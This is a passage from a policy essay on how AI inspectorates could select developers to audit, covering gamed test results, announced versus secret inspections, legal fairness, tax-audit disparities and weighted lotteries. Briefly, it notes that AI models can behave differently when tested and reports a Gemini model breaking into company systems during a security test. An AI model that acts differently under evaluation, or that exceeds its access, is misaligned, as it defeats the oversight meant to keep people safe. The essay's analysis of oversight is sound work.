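An AI developer can do something similar with test results by publishing the best of several. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10 percent of attempts, and the developer runs a test of 100 attempts ten times. The lowest of the ten results would average a little under 6 percent by chance alone. If the developer publishes only that result, every number in its report is true, but the model looks almost twice as safe as it is.

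Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, has let developers publish only the scores they liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. In tests for dangerous abilities, developers want a low score, and they can lower it by giving the model few attempts and poor tools.

A developer could mislead inspectors with an incident report that is vague but true. For example, "unexpected network activity during an evaluation" could describe either a harmless settings error or the attack on Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the independent experts on the AI Act's scientific panel worry that many incidents may go unreported.

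Risk scores are the most vulnerable to this kind of gaming because they rank developers by the same numbers that developers are improving. Sweeps are almost as vulnerable because developers write their own answers. Developers can't game a lottery this way because no number affects the draw.

Inspectors can ask for every run of a test instead of a summary, and fix the test and the number of attempts before the developer starts. They can also interview staff, as the GAO wanted OSHA to do, and visit a random sample of developers with low scores or missing reports. But a frontier developer runs far more tests than an inspectorate could repeat, and staff who fear for their jobs may be no franker than injured workers. A strict reporting rule also gives developers a reason not to run the test, so inspectors need to treat a missing test as a bad result.

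### Good behaviour on inspection days

The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many air-quality monitors measure particles on only one day in six, and publishes the calendar in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare monitored days with unmonitored ones. The air was cleaner on monitored days, by only about 1.6 percent on average, but by more in periods of high pollution, when a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments were helping to time the reductions.

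Volkswagen cheated on official emissions tests without needing to know their dates. Its engineers gave diesel cars software that recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

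Regulators had tested these cars for years and found nothing. Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board, and published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. It admitted the deception only in September 2015, after American regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

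An AI developer could turn on all its monitoring for the week of a visit, postpone its riskiest tests until the inspectors had left, or give them a version of the model with additional safeguards. AI models can also behave differently when tested, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

Firms can game any method that relies on occasional visits if they know when the visits will happen. A four-year rota is the worst case, and OSHA's exemption for recently inspected workplaces has a similar effect. A lottery helps only if the date is also secret. The AI Office will find secrecy difficult because its decision requesting access to a model must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit, so the developer learns roughly what the evaluators will look at and when. The European Commission can at least have the provider stop logging its access.

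Where surprise inspections are impossible, compulsory records of tests and internal use help because they let an inspector check what happened in the weeks before the visit. A developer could still delete entries or never create them, and an inspector who doesn't know what should be there may not notice. Copies sent to the regulator or a third party as events happen are harder for the developer to alter, though they give thieves another target.

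The satellite and the instruments on the road worked because they measured the real activity without the firm's help. Inspectors could do the same with a released model by opening ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer, and comparing the model's answers with those it gave during the official evaluation. They can't do this with a model that only the developer's staff use. The nearest equivalent there is a permanent team with its own access, and this is the strongest reason to prefer such a team.

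### Preparing for the announced subject

Firms that know the subject of the next inspection can improve in that area and cut back elsewhere. Chicago schools did this after the city attached serious consequences to tests in reading and mathematics (Jacob 2005, *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*). Scores on those tests rose sharply, but younger pupils did not improve in the same way on a state test that carried no consequences. Teachers also shifted attention away from science and social studies.

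Inspectors should sometimes announce whom they will audit. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), by the economist Edward Lazear, shows why with the example of police patrols. If police announce where they will patrol, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If police keep the locations secret, drivers face a small risk of being caught on every road. Secrecy works on all the roads if that risk is enough to make drivers slow down. Otherwise, they speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce a few roads and at least make those safe. Lazear applied the same reasoning to pupils. Those who find learning easy will study everything for a test with secret questions, while those who find it very hard may give up unless they know what to study.

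Suppose an AI inspectorate visits a developer every year and has time to check two of its ten safeguards. The developer saves an amount G for each safeguard it skips and pays a penalty F for each missing one that the inspectors find. Assume that inspectors always notice if a safeguard they check is missing, and that the developer keeps a safeguard whenever the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds the saving. If the inspectors choose the two at random and in secret, each safeguard has a 20 percent chance of being checked, so the developer keeps them only if F is more than five times G.

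The inspectorate can also choose an option between full secrecy and full disclosure by announcing a list of seven safeguards and secretly drawing two, which gives each a 29 percent chance of being drawn. The table shows how many of the ten safeguards the developer would keep.

| Penalty | All ten secret | Two announced | Seven announced, two of them drawn in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × G | 0 | 2 | 0 |
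| 4 × G | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 × G | 10 | 2 | 7 |

Inspectors should announce exactly what they will check when penalties are low and announce nothing when penalties are high. In between, they should announce a list that is longer than they can cover but short enough that the chance of a check still deters violations. For a provider with €20 billion in turnover, the highest European fine is €600 million. If inspectors could check two of ten safeguards, keeping their choice secret would deter the provider from any shortcut worth less than €120 million, provided that the Commission imposed the full fine for each violation. At the same inspection rate, a state whose highest fine was $1 million could use secrecy to deter only shortcuts worth less than $200,000, and would do better to announce its checks.

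The example leaves out firms that fall short by mistake. Announcing what inspectors will check can help a developer that doesn't know its test environment is weak, while keeping it secret can't. The example also treats all ten safeguards as equally important. If one of them prevents most of the harm, inspectors should check it every year and can say so openly, as long as a developer can pass only by having the safeguard. Announcements go wrong most often because they don't meet this condition. If inspectors ask for a description of the test environment, the developer will prepare a description, but if they try to break out of it, the developer has to make it secure.

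Sector sweeps are the easiest to game, because the regulator has to tell every firm the subject. The developers that received the AI Office's first requests now know that it cares about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The table gives a rough way to decide how much time an inspectorate should reserve for unannounced subjects.

### Which methods are most exposed

| Method | Staying off the list | Improving the indicator | Behaving well only when watched | Preparing for the theme |
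|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | High if compute determines both the list and the score | Very high | High if the firm knows the date | Moderate, if the regulator publishes its indicators |
| Sector sweep | Low if letters also go to firms below the threshold | High, because firms write the answers | High, because an answer describes one moment | Very high |
| Random selection | Low if the list is broad | None | Low if the date is secret and records cover the whole year | Low if inspectors also draw the subjects |
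| Continuous supervision | Very high | Moderate, because the team sees records but relies partly on the firm's summaries | Low | Low |

The entries are judgements based on the cases above, since nobody has tested the four methods against each other on AI developers.

Continuous supervision does well in the last two columns because a developer can't time its good behaviour around supervisors who are always there. The developer then has more to gain from influencing them. It can choose which employees brief them, decide which alerts appear in the daily summary, and explain an odd result before they have formed a view of it. A rule against false statements doesn't prevent this, because the developer can do it all without lying. Such influence also adds to the risk of capture. To detect it, the inspectorate could have officials from outside the team re-examine a sample of the alerts that the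 team dismissed.

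## What would make the choice of developer fair

A method that firms can't game can still treat them unfairly. If an inspectorate draws ten developers by lot, a start-up with 40 employees may get a visit while a company a hundred times its size gets none. Whether that is fair depends on which of four meanings of "fair" one uses.

Fairness can mean that inspectors apply the same criteria to every firm, whatever they think of its owners. It can mean that every firm has the same chance of a visit. It can mean that firms are inspected in proportion to the harm they could do. It can also mean equal error rates across groups of firms, such as large and small or domestic and foreign, so that inspectors visit the same share of safe firms in each group and miss the same share of dangerous ones.

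Two invented developers show how these meanings conflict. Hazel, one of the six frontier developers in the invented jurisdiction, has 4,000 employees. Rowan, one of the other 34 developers, has 40. As before, a dangerous practice would cause 100 units of harm at Hazel and 5 at Rowan.

| Meaning of fairness | Draw ten of the 40 by lot | Visit all six frontier developers and draw four of the other 34 |
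|---|---|---|
| Same rule for all | Yes | Yes |
| Same chance for all | Yes, 25 percent each | No, 100 percent for Hazel and 12 percent for Rowan |
| Burden in proportion to danger | No, Hazel could do 20 times as much harm but has the same chance | Closer, Hazel gets visits 8.5 times as often |
| Equal error rates | Yes, in both groups a quarter of safe firms get a needless visit and three-quarters of dangerous firms get none | No, inspectors visit every safe frontier developer but miss 88 percent of dangerous firms elsewhere |

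Better information would reduce this conflict but not remove it. As long as inspectors visit frontier developers more often because those developers could do more harm, safe frontier developers will get more needless visits than safe small firms.

An inspection also burdens a small firm more than a large one. If it requires 200 days of work from the firm's staff, it uses about 2.3 percent of Rowan's annual staff time and 0.02 percent of Hazel's. Inspectors can correct for this by shortening visits to small firms, without changing how they choose which firms to inspect.

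Danger should count most in choosing which developer to audit, because the people a careless developer could hurt have a stronger claim to protection than companies have to an even share of inspections. Equal chances of being chosen matter among firms that look alike to the inspector. Comparing error rates across firms is most useful as a check afterwards, since a large gap that danger doesn't explain suggests a fault in the method.

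### A plumbing company in Idaho

American constitutional law mainly requires that the same rule apply to everyone. On 11 September 1975, an OSHA inspector came to Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about the company. The inspector said no, it had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a search warrant, and because the inspector had none, Barlow refused to let him into the employees' area. A federal court ordered Barlow to admit the inspector, but he refused again and went to court himself.

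In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. An OSHA inspector whom the owner turns away therefore needs a warrant or an equivalent order. OSHA can get one without evidence that the firm has broken the law, by showing that it chose the firm under a general plan "derived from neutral sources". The Court's examples were how employees in different industries are spread across an area and how often the agency wants to inspect each part of it.

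The Court's main reason was that, without warrants, officials in the field would have "almost unbridled discretion" over when to search and whom. A judge who reviews the plan first can confirm that it uses neutral criteria, and the owner learns from the warrant what the inspector may examine. The government objected that inspectors would lose the advantage of surprise if they needed warrants. The Court expected most owners to let inspectors in without one. If an owner refused, the inspector could get a warrant without telling the owner and come back unannounced.

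Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that the Constitution allows warrants only on "probable cause", which a routine inspection by definition lacks. He would have allowed the inspections without warrants. He was right that the majority had loosened the requirement considerably, but the looser version suits unprompted inspections because the inspector has to explain how the agency chose the firm rather than what it suspects the firm of doing.

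Since then, OSHA has had to be able to show a judge how a workplace got on its list. A U.S. Department of Justice brief quotes a court that found "random, nonarbitrary selection" in a steel company's case, and a federal court in Louisiana that accepted high rates of lost-workday injuries as "reasonable and neutral criteria". A risk score can therefore be legally neutral even though it singles out firms with bad records, as long as it doesn't depend on an official's opinion of the firm. This is probably one reason OSHA uses software, rather than local managers, to pick workplaces from its current lists.

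A US state that gained the power to inspect AI developers would probably have to meet the same standard. The Court made an exception for industries with a long tradition of close supervision, such as liquor and firearms, but AI probably wouldn't qualify, since California passed its frontier AI law only in 2025. A plan to visit every developer above a compute threshold once a year would be easy to defend, unlike a plan to visit "developers of concern".

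The Court also thought a warrant's limits were especially important for documents, and most of the evidence at an AI developer is documents and data. It held that inspectors need no warrant to observe what the public can observe. On that reasoning, they could presumably test a released model through an ordinary customer account, or search the open internet for messages left by a developer's agents, without justifying their choice of developer to a judge.

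### Fairness duties in the EU and the UK

Two general principles of EU law bind the AI Office. Equal treatment requires officials to treat comparable cases alike and different cases differently, unless they have an objective reason not to. Proportionality requires a measure to suit its aim and go no further than necessary.

The rules on model evaluations apply proportionality only to how an evaluation is conducted, by requiring that the access the European Commission requests be appropriate to its purpose.

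A developer would have difficulty challenging its selection on grounds of equal treatment. The AI Office, for example, did not send its first safety questions to developers with which it was already in close dialogue. A developer that received the questions could argue that the Office had favoured its competitors, but the Office could reply that it already had their information.

To make this argument, a developer would need to know which others had been left out, and the Commission has not disclosed that. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral had not replied when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had chosen them. Even a successful comparison might not help a developer that had broken the rules, since EU courts do not normally cancel a penalty just because the Commission did not pursue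 another offender.

The procedural rights also begin late. A provider can ask to see the file only after it receives the Commission's preliminary findings, which it has at least 21 days to answer. The file excludes the Commission's internal documents, which would presumably include any note on why officials picked that provider. A provider that officials evaluate and clear receives no preliminary findings, so it has no right to see the file under these rules.

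British law tends to favour regulating in proportion to danger. Under *Exercise of regulatory functions*, in the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, regulators must have regard to the principle that their work should be transparent, accountable, proportionate and consistent, and "targeted only at cases in which action is needed". Under the *Regulators' Code* (2014), they should also base their activities on risk. Nearly all regulators must take the Code into account, including the UK's data protection regulator (ICO, *Regulator's code*) and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2014), the Financial Conduct Authority. Having regard to a principle means considering it seriously, so a regulator can depart from it for a good reason.

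Read strictly, the 2006 Act's wording on targeting would rule out a lottery, since nobody knows whether action is needed at a firm drawn at random. A regulator could reply that it needs a few random visits to check its risk assessments. The Hampton review, which led to the Act, allowed for such visits.

### Tax audits that ignored race

A neutral rule can still burden one group much more than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million American tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The IRS does not use race to select returns. It does not record race either, so the study estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods, and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

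Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS audited about 3 percent of Black claimants and 1 percent of the others. The difference persisted among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, so unpaid tax did not explain it.

Much of the explanation is what the IRS was looking for. Its main selection program for these returns searched for people who had claimed too much in credits, often because they listed a child who didn't qualify. About 27 percent of Black claimants had made an error about a dependant, compared with 16 percent of other claimants. The researchers suggest that marriage rates contribute, since the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. But the largest sums of unpaid tax came from business owners who hid enough income to appear eligible for the credit, and they were disproportionately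 not Black.

Using nearly 72,000 random audits, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing the same number of claimants.

| How the claimants are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00 percent | 1.04 percent |
| Highest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84 percent | 1.09 percent |
| Highest actual overclaimed credits | 2.31 percent | 1.23 percent |
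| Highest predicted unpaid tax of any kind | 0.45 percent | 1.71 percent |
| Highest actual unpaid tax of any kind | 0.74 percent | 1.63 percent |

In the simulation, changing the target from credits to all unpaid tax reversed the gap. Better prediction alone would have narrowed it only partly (third row). Missing data was one likely source of prediction error. The IRS uses birth certificates to check claims about children, and the certificates of children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lacked information about the father.

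The new target would make audits more expensive. Auditing a return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other returns claiming the credit. The researchers estimate that the extra unpaid tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants in the short term.

An AI inspectorate faces a similar choice about what its score should predict. If the score predicts paperwork faults, such as a missing summary of training data, it will send inspectors mostly to small developers with no compliance staff, even if size is not among its indicators. If it predicts expected harm, inspectors will go mostly to frontier developers. The comparison is imperfect because an unfair burden on small companies is a lesser wrong than one on a racial minority. But predicting the wrong thing would also waste visits that could have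 prevented harm.

The study also gives a reason to keep some inspections random. Without random inspections, the researchers could not have estimated what inspections with a different target would find, and an AI inspectorate could not compare its error rates across groups of developers.

### Developers that disclose, and developers out of reach

The developer that discloses the most may also attract the most inspections. On 18 September 2026, Google reported that one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, partly by guessing credentials. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. Those two had also volunteered documents, according to Euronews, but the AI Office sent them formal questions anyway and may soon open its first cases against them. A developer that had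 kept similar incidents secret would have received no questions about them.

The Office can hardly ignore a break-in because the developer was honest about it. The difficulty is what other developers will conclude. Suppose an investigation costs a developer an amount V, and a hidden incident comes to light with probability q. A developer caught hiding one pays V and an extra penalty S. If it cares only about cost, it will come forward when

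V ≤ q × (V + S), or S ≥ V × (1 − q)/q

If one hidden incident in ten comes to light, the extra penalty for hiding it must be at least nine times the cost of the investigation to remove the financial incentive to hide it. If inspectors halved the cost for developers that came forward, such as through a shorter investigation and a lower fine, a penalty of four times the full cost would be enough. Inspectors could also use a disclosure to choose a subject and put the same questions to every developer, so that the one that came forward would face an inquiry along with its competitors.

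Anyone can download and test a model whose weights are published, so inspectors can find its faults without asking for access, while the faults of a closed model may stay hidden. A fair comparison would put both models through the same tests and require the closed model's developer to give inspectors access. Faults in an open-weight model may be harder to correct, however, because its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

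Foreign developers are harder to audit because officials can't enter an office in another country without that country's consent, and they may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no local assets. An inspectorate under pressure to complete visits will therefore start to favour domestic firms. Dangerous foreign developers would then escape audits more often, and domestic firms could fairly complain that they were audited more because they were nearby. The inspectorate should keep foreign developers on the selection list, record each time it passes one over for practical reasons, and examine what it can remotely. A government can also make access to its market depend on cooperation, although this won't stop people from downloading published weights.

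### Inspections as punishment

A government could also use inspections against a critic. AI developers take public positions on regulation, as in September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed a slower pace of development. A government that disliked such a campaign could order a full inspection of the company that led it. The company would have trouble proving the motive, because inspectors who look hard enough at a large developer will probably find some fault that seems to justify the visit.

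This is the danger the Supreme Court had in mind when it insisted on neutral criteria. The justices traced the Fourth Amendment partly to the colonists' anger at British customs officers, who could search wherever they liked for smuggled goods. But a warrant protects only the firm that gets a visit. Officials can also reward a friendly company by leaving it alone, and nobody complains about an inspection that didn't happen. To catch this, someone outside the inspectorate has to see which firms it passed over and why.

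A lottery helps only if outsiders can check it. Suppose that two of the six frontier developers have criticised the government, and the inspectorate's draw picks those two for surprise visits. A fair draw would do this one time in 15, but the two critics would have good reason to be suspicious, and an official's assurance would not change that. They might accept the result if they could repeat the draw themselves from a seed that the inspectorate had fixed in advance.

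Permanently supervising every frontier developer leaves officials little choice about which firms to inspect, but they still decide how much to demand of each one. A resident team could demand ten times as many documents from a firm that criticizes officials as from its competitors. An outside reviewer would therefore need to compare the demands made on each firm, as well as check which firms are supervised.

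### Reasons, appeals and outside review

Written reasons are the easiest safeguard to provide. They should name the inspection plan and the facts that brought the firm under it. In Barlow's case, OSHA told the court in its application that the inspection was part of a programme, but didn't describe the programme or explain why the company fell within it. The inspectorate can write the reasons before the visit and give them to the firm when the inspectors arrive, so the visit can still be a surprise. But officials can write a neutral reason for a choice they made on other grounds.

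An appeal before the visit would be worse than none in many cases, because it would give a developer weeks to tidy up. An appeal afterwards preserves surprise but comes too late to spare the firm the inspection. It is still worth having if a court or tribunal can throw out evidence from an improper selection, since that gives officials a reason to select properly. The American compromise, in which a judge checks the plan before the visit without hearing the firm, comes closest to protecting firms in time.

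Outside review of the selection list deserves the most effort because it can catch both firms that officials singled out and firms they spared. The reviewer should see the indicators, the weights, every draw and every departure from the ranking, and be able to rerun the selection. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. Merely signing off a finished list would not be meaningful review. Reviewers could also ask whose software the inspectorate uses, since an agency that ranks AI developers with an AI model might be relying on a model from one of the firms on its list.

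Elzayn and colleagues' work shows what outside review can find. The IRS gave members of the team details of its selection process but did not let them publish anything that would help taxpayers avoid an audit. The team could still report the size of the gap and explain its main cause.

### Publishing the method but not the weights

Published criteria let a developer check whether inspectors followed their own rules, but they also let it see which numbers to improve. Secrecy deters only under certain conditions, as the example of the ten safeguards showed. Karanicolas advises agencies to lean towards openness and withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm enforcement and that harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

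One compromise is for inspectors to publish their selection method but keep the weight given to each factor and the upcoming draws secret. The IRS does something similar. The government has disclosed that the IRS checks claims for children against custody and birth records and does not consider race or place of residence, but it keeps the details of selection confidential.

The tax case also shows that a list of indicators is not enough. A reader who knew that the IRS ignored race would have expected equal treatment. The important facts were what the search targeted and how often each group was audited. An AI inspectorate should therefore publish who is on the selection list, which indicators it uses, what kind of fault the score is meant to predict, and how often it visited and found faults in each group of firms. With only six frontier developers, figures for small groups could identify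 a firm, so some of those figures would have to go to the reviewer instead of being published.

The inspectorate mainly needs to keep secret the indicators that a developer can improve without becoming safer, such as the number of safety staff, which a developer can raise by changing job titles. It can publish the others in full.

Officials might also be tempted to adjust secret weights until a firm they had chosen ranked highest. The inspectorate can guard against this by giving the reviewer a sealed copy at the start of the year and publishing a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the weights. It could release the weights and the seeds of past draws some years later, once firms could no longer use them to avoid a visit.

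The score's weights will not stay secret for long in an industry this small. Six frontier developers can tell each other who was inspected and when, and a former inspector may go to work for one of them. Changing the weights each year would help a little, but frequent changes make it harder to learn whether the score works. The dates of future visits and the results of future draws are easier to keep secret, because nobody can work them out from past inspections.

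## How the methods could be combined, with numbers

Few regulators rely on one method. OSHA ranks workplaces by injury rate, checks a random sample of the low rates and runs a separate programme on heat hazards. The American regulator of company auditors combines methods more systematically and publishes enough figures for outsiders to compare the methods.

### Yearly visits for the largest audit firms

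The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Under its procedures for 2026, it inspects a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 companies, and at least once every three calendar years if it audits 100 or fewer. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms, 14 of them in the yearly group, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

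The threshold measures size, which is a poor guide to careless work. Inspectors found that about 61 percent of the audits they reviewed at small firms outside the global networks, which are on the three-year cycle, lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, compared with 20 percent at the four largest firms. But the largest four also audit the companies that make up about 80 percent of the stock market's value, so a bad audit by one of them can hurt far more investors. An AI inspectorate that visits every frontier developer each year would be following the same reasoning.

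The PCAOB chooses which audits to review at each large firm, and the firm has no say in any of the choices. In 2025 it reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits, according to its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). Inspectors picked 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a "target team" picked the other four to study specific topics, such as work that the firm had sent to offshore centres. The target team studies the same topics at several firms, so its work is effectively a small sector sweep.

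At the firms the PCAOB inspects every year, 15 percent of picks were random in 2018 and 22 percent in 2019, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). At Deloitte, 19 percent were random in 2025. The PCAOB says it makes random picks to be unpredictable. Whitehouse (2015) reported that James Doty, then its chairman, also wondered whether random picks could show how widespread deficiencies were.

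The reports on Deloitte, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers allow a rough test. The table shows the three firms' combined figures for audits with serious deficiencies.

| Inspection year | Chosen by risk | Chosen at random or by the target team |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 of 128 (22 percent) | 9 of 43 (21 percent) |
| 2024 | 28 of 144 (19 percent) | 4 of 47 (9 percent) |
| 2025 | 16 of 144 (11 percent) | 1 of 48 (2 percent) |

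In 2025, 16 of the 17 deficient audits were risk picks, but so were three-quarters of all the audits picked, so most of the deficient ones would probably have been risk picks even if the risk assessment didn't help. Over the three years, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 17 percent of risk picks and 10 percent of the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. The assessment probably helps, but it hardly did in 2023. The PCAOB warns that its picks are not a representative sample and that results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms.

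Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's current chairman, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young. He has said that audit firms work out which clients the PCAOB is likely to choose and send "an army of people" to go over those files, as Ho (2026) reported in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*. That is a good argument for random selection, but Logothetis wants inspections to become much more risk-based. He would start from each firm's own ranking of its risky clients and challenge it where inspectors disagree. An AI inspectorate could likewise ask a developer which of its models and tests worry it most. The answer would be useful, but a developer that knew its answer would guide the visit could leave things out, so inspectors would still need to choose some records at random.

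### A lottery with unequal odds

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, chooses some of its inspections by a random draw that also takes risk into account. The convention covers thousands of ordinary chemical plants that a government could convert to make weapons. According to OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), the inspectorate must select these plants at random, but the odds are unequal. The convention lists three factors that can change a plant's odds: a fair spread of inspections across countries, what the inspectorate knows about the plant, and proposals from member states. Sengupta (2018) explains that inspectors concentrate on plants that make chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

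Between April 2000 and December 2007 the OPCW inspected 521 of more than 4,560 such plants, or about 67 a year. At that pace it would need almost 70 years to inspect them all, so the weights largely determine which plants are ever inspected. Member states have argued about the method for years. The OPCW introduced one version in 2007, replaced it in 2011 with an interim measure, and was still reporting on that measure's performance in 2023. Agreeing on weights for a lottery seems to be as hard for member states as agreeing on weights for a score would be for inspectors.

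Suppose an AI inspectorate has four visits for the 34 developers outside the frontier in the invented jurisdiction. A score flags eight of them. Each flagged firm gets three tickets and each of the others gets one, for a total of 50. If each firm's chance of a visit is proportional to its tickets, a flagged firm has a 24 percent chance and an unflagged one 8 percent, so no firm can be certain whether it will be visited.

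The OPCW also lowers the odds for plants that it has already visited for another reason. According to its training slides, such a plant counts as inspected in the draw but stays eligible. For selecting AI developers, this would be better than OSHA's 36-month exemption. A developer that had just been inspected, or audited under the Illinois law, could lose some of its tickets but keep at least one.

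### Harrington's two groups

Inspectors can also base a firm's odds of being audited on its record. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), by the economist Winston Harrington, tries to explain why most American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though inspectors came seldom and rarely fined anyone. It proposes that firms also care about how closely the regulator will watch them in future.

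In the model, the regulator puts firms into two groups and inspects one lightly and the other heavily. If inspectors catch a firm in the light group breaking the rules, it moves to the heavy group, and it may return if they later find it complying.

In the invented jurisdiction, 20 of the 40 developers are in the light group and 20 are in the heavy group. The inspectorate makes ten visits, each of which detects any violation. It makes two to the light group, so each firm there has a 10 percent chance of a visit, and eight to the heavy group, where the chance is 40 percent. A firm caught breaking the rules in the light group moves to the heavy group but pays no fine. In the heavy group, a firm caught breaking the rules pays a fine F, and one found complying has a one in four chance of returning to the light group. Skipping a safeguard saves a firm G every year, and F is twice G. Firms give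 a cost next year 90 percent of the weight of the same cost this year.

1. Under an equal lottery, each firm has a 25 percent chance of a visit and an expected fine of 0.5 × G. Every firm skips the safeguard.
2. In the heavy group, the expected fine is 0.4 × 2G = 0.8G. This is still less than G, so the fine alone would not make a firm comply.
3. A complying firm in the heavy group also has a 10 percent chance (0.4 × 0.25) of returning to the light group, where it can skip the safeguard again. The firm pays G this year that a light-group firm saves, and the difference shrinks by a fifth each year as firms change groups. Over time, being in the light group is worth G ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6G.
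4. The chance of returning is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 3.6G, or about 0.32G. Added to the expected fine, it makes 1.12G, which is more than G, so firms in the heavy group comply.
5. In the light group, the risk of being moved costs a firm only 0.32G, so it skips the safeguard.

Inspectors catch two light-group firms a year and release two from the heavy group, so the groups stay the same size. Half the firms comply at any time, whereas none would under the equal lottery with the same ten visits and the same fine. Nobody pays the fine, as in Harrington's puzzle. The lottery would need a fine of 4G to make any firm comply, while the two-group system needs about 1.7G.

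However, the other half of the firms still break the rules. If the missing safeguard could lead to a disaster, a legislature should prefer a fine high enough to make every firm comply. Harrington's scheme can get some firms to comply when fines are weak, such as the $1 million that New York and Illinois allow for a first violation. It requires firms to know which group they are in, and it works less well if inspectors miss faults.

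### Keeping the score honest

A regulator that sends visits wherever a score points will learn only about firms that the score already suspects. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, working with the IRS, proposed a remedy in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2023). Instead of keeping random audits separate, their method uses the same audits to recover unpaid tax and to estimate the total:

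- A model predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
- The method groups returns with similar predictions and gives each group a chance of audit. Groups with higher predictions get a higher chance, but no group's chance is zero.
- The agency draws returns at random within each group.
- After the audits, analysts divide each result by the chance that its return had of selection, so that rarely chosen returns count for more. The total is an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers.
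- The model learns from the new results, and the cycle starts again the next year.

The method found about as much unpaid tax in returns from the agency's past random audits as methods designed only to find unpaid tax. It also corrects the score, because if the model underestimates the unpaid tax on a certain kind of return, occasional audits of those returns will eventually expose the mistake.

Dividing by the chance of selection works badly with few firms. In the weighted lottery above, suppose the year's four visits find one faulty firm, an unflagged one with an 8 percent chance of selection. The estimate is then 1 ÷ 0.08, or 12.5 faulty firms among the 34. If the faulty firm had been flagged, the estimate would be about four, and if the inspectors had found no faulty firms, it would be zero. These estimates are right on average over many years but nearly useless in any single year.

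### Six, two and two

With ten visits for the 40 developers, a regulator could visit each of the six frontier developers once, on a secret date. Two more visits could go to the highest-scoring firms among the other 34, and the last two to firms chosen at random from the remaining 32. A regulator with more staff could replace the first six visits with permanent teams.

A firm that the score never picks has a 2 in 32 chance of a visit each year, or about 6 percent, and a 28 percent chance of at least one visit over five years (1 − 0.9375^5). This is a weak deterrent, because if an inspection finds a hidden fault 60 percent of the time, the fine would have to be about 27 times the gain from breaking the rule. Based on Harrington's model, inspectors could improve deterrence at little expense by putting any firm with a fault at the front of the queue for the next year's score visits until it passes.

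If each reply takes a twentieth of the work of an inspection, questioning all 34 firms to get data for the score would use up 1.7 of the four inspections available for firms outside the frontier. The inspectorate would do better to use filings it already has and send a short questionnaire every few years.

The table compares the scheme with ten visits by score and ten by lot, on the assumption that every visit finds the fault. The good score flags 80 percent of dangerous firms and 20 percent of safe ones, as in the earlier example. The bad score flags 10 percent of dangerous firms and 20 percent of safe ones, as might happen if careless developers learned to improve their numbers. Both scores measure only carelessness, not how powerful a firm's models are. All these figures are invented.

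| Method | Dangerous firms found if both are at the frontier | If one is | If neither is | Average harm prevented in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined scheme, good score | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 32 units |
| Combined scheme, bad score | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 31 units |
| Ten visits by good score | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 31 units |
| Ten visits by bad score | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6 units |
| Ten visits by lot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 units |

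If the two dangerous firms could be any of the 40, there would be a 2 percent chance that both are at the frontier, a 26 percent chance that only one is, and a 72 percent chance that neither is. In the most common case, where neither is, the combined scheme finds no more dangerous firms than a lottery, and with a bad score it finds fewer. It does well in the last column because a dangerous practice does 100 units of harm at the frontier and 5 elsewhere.

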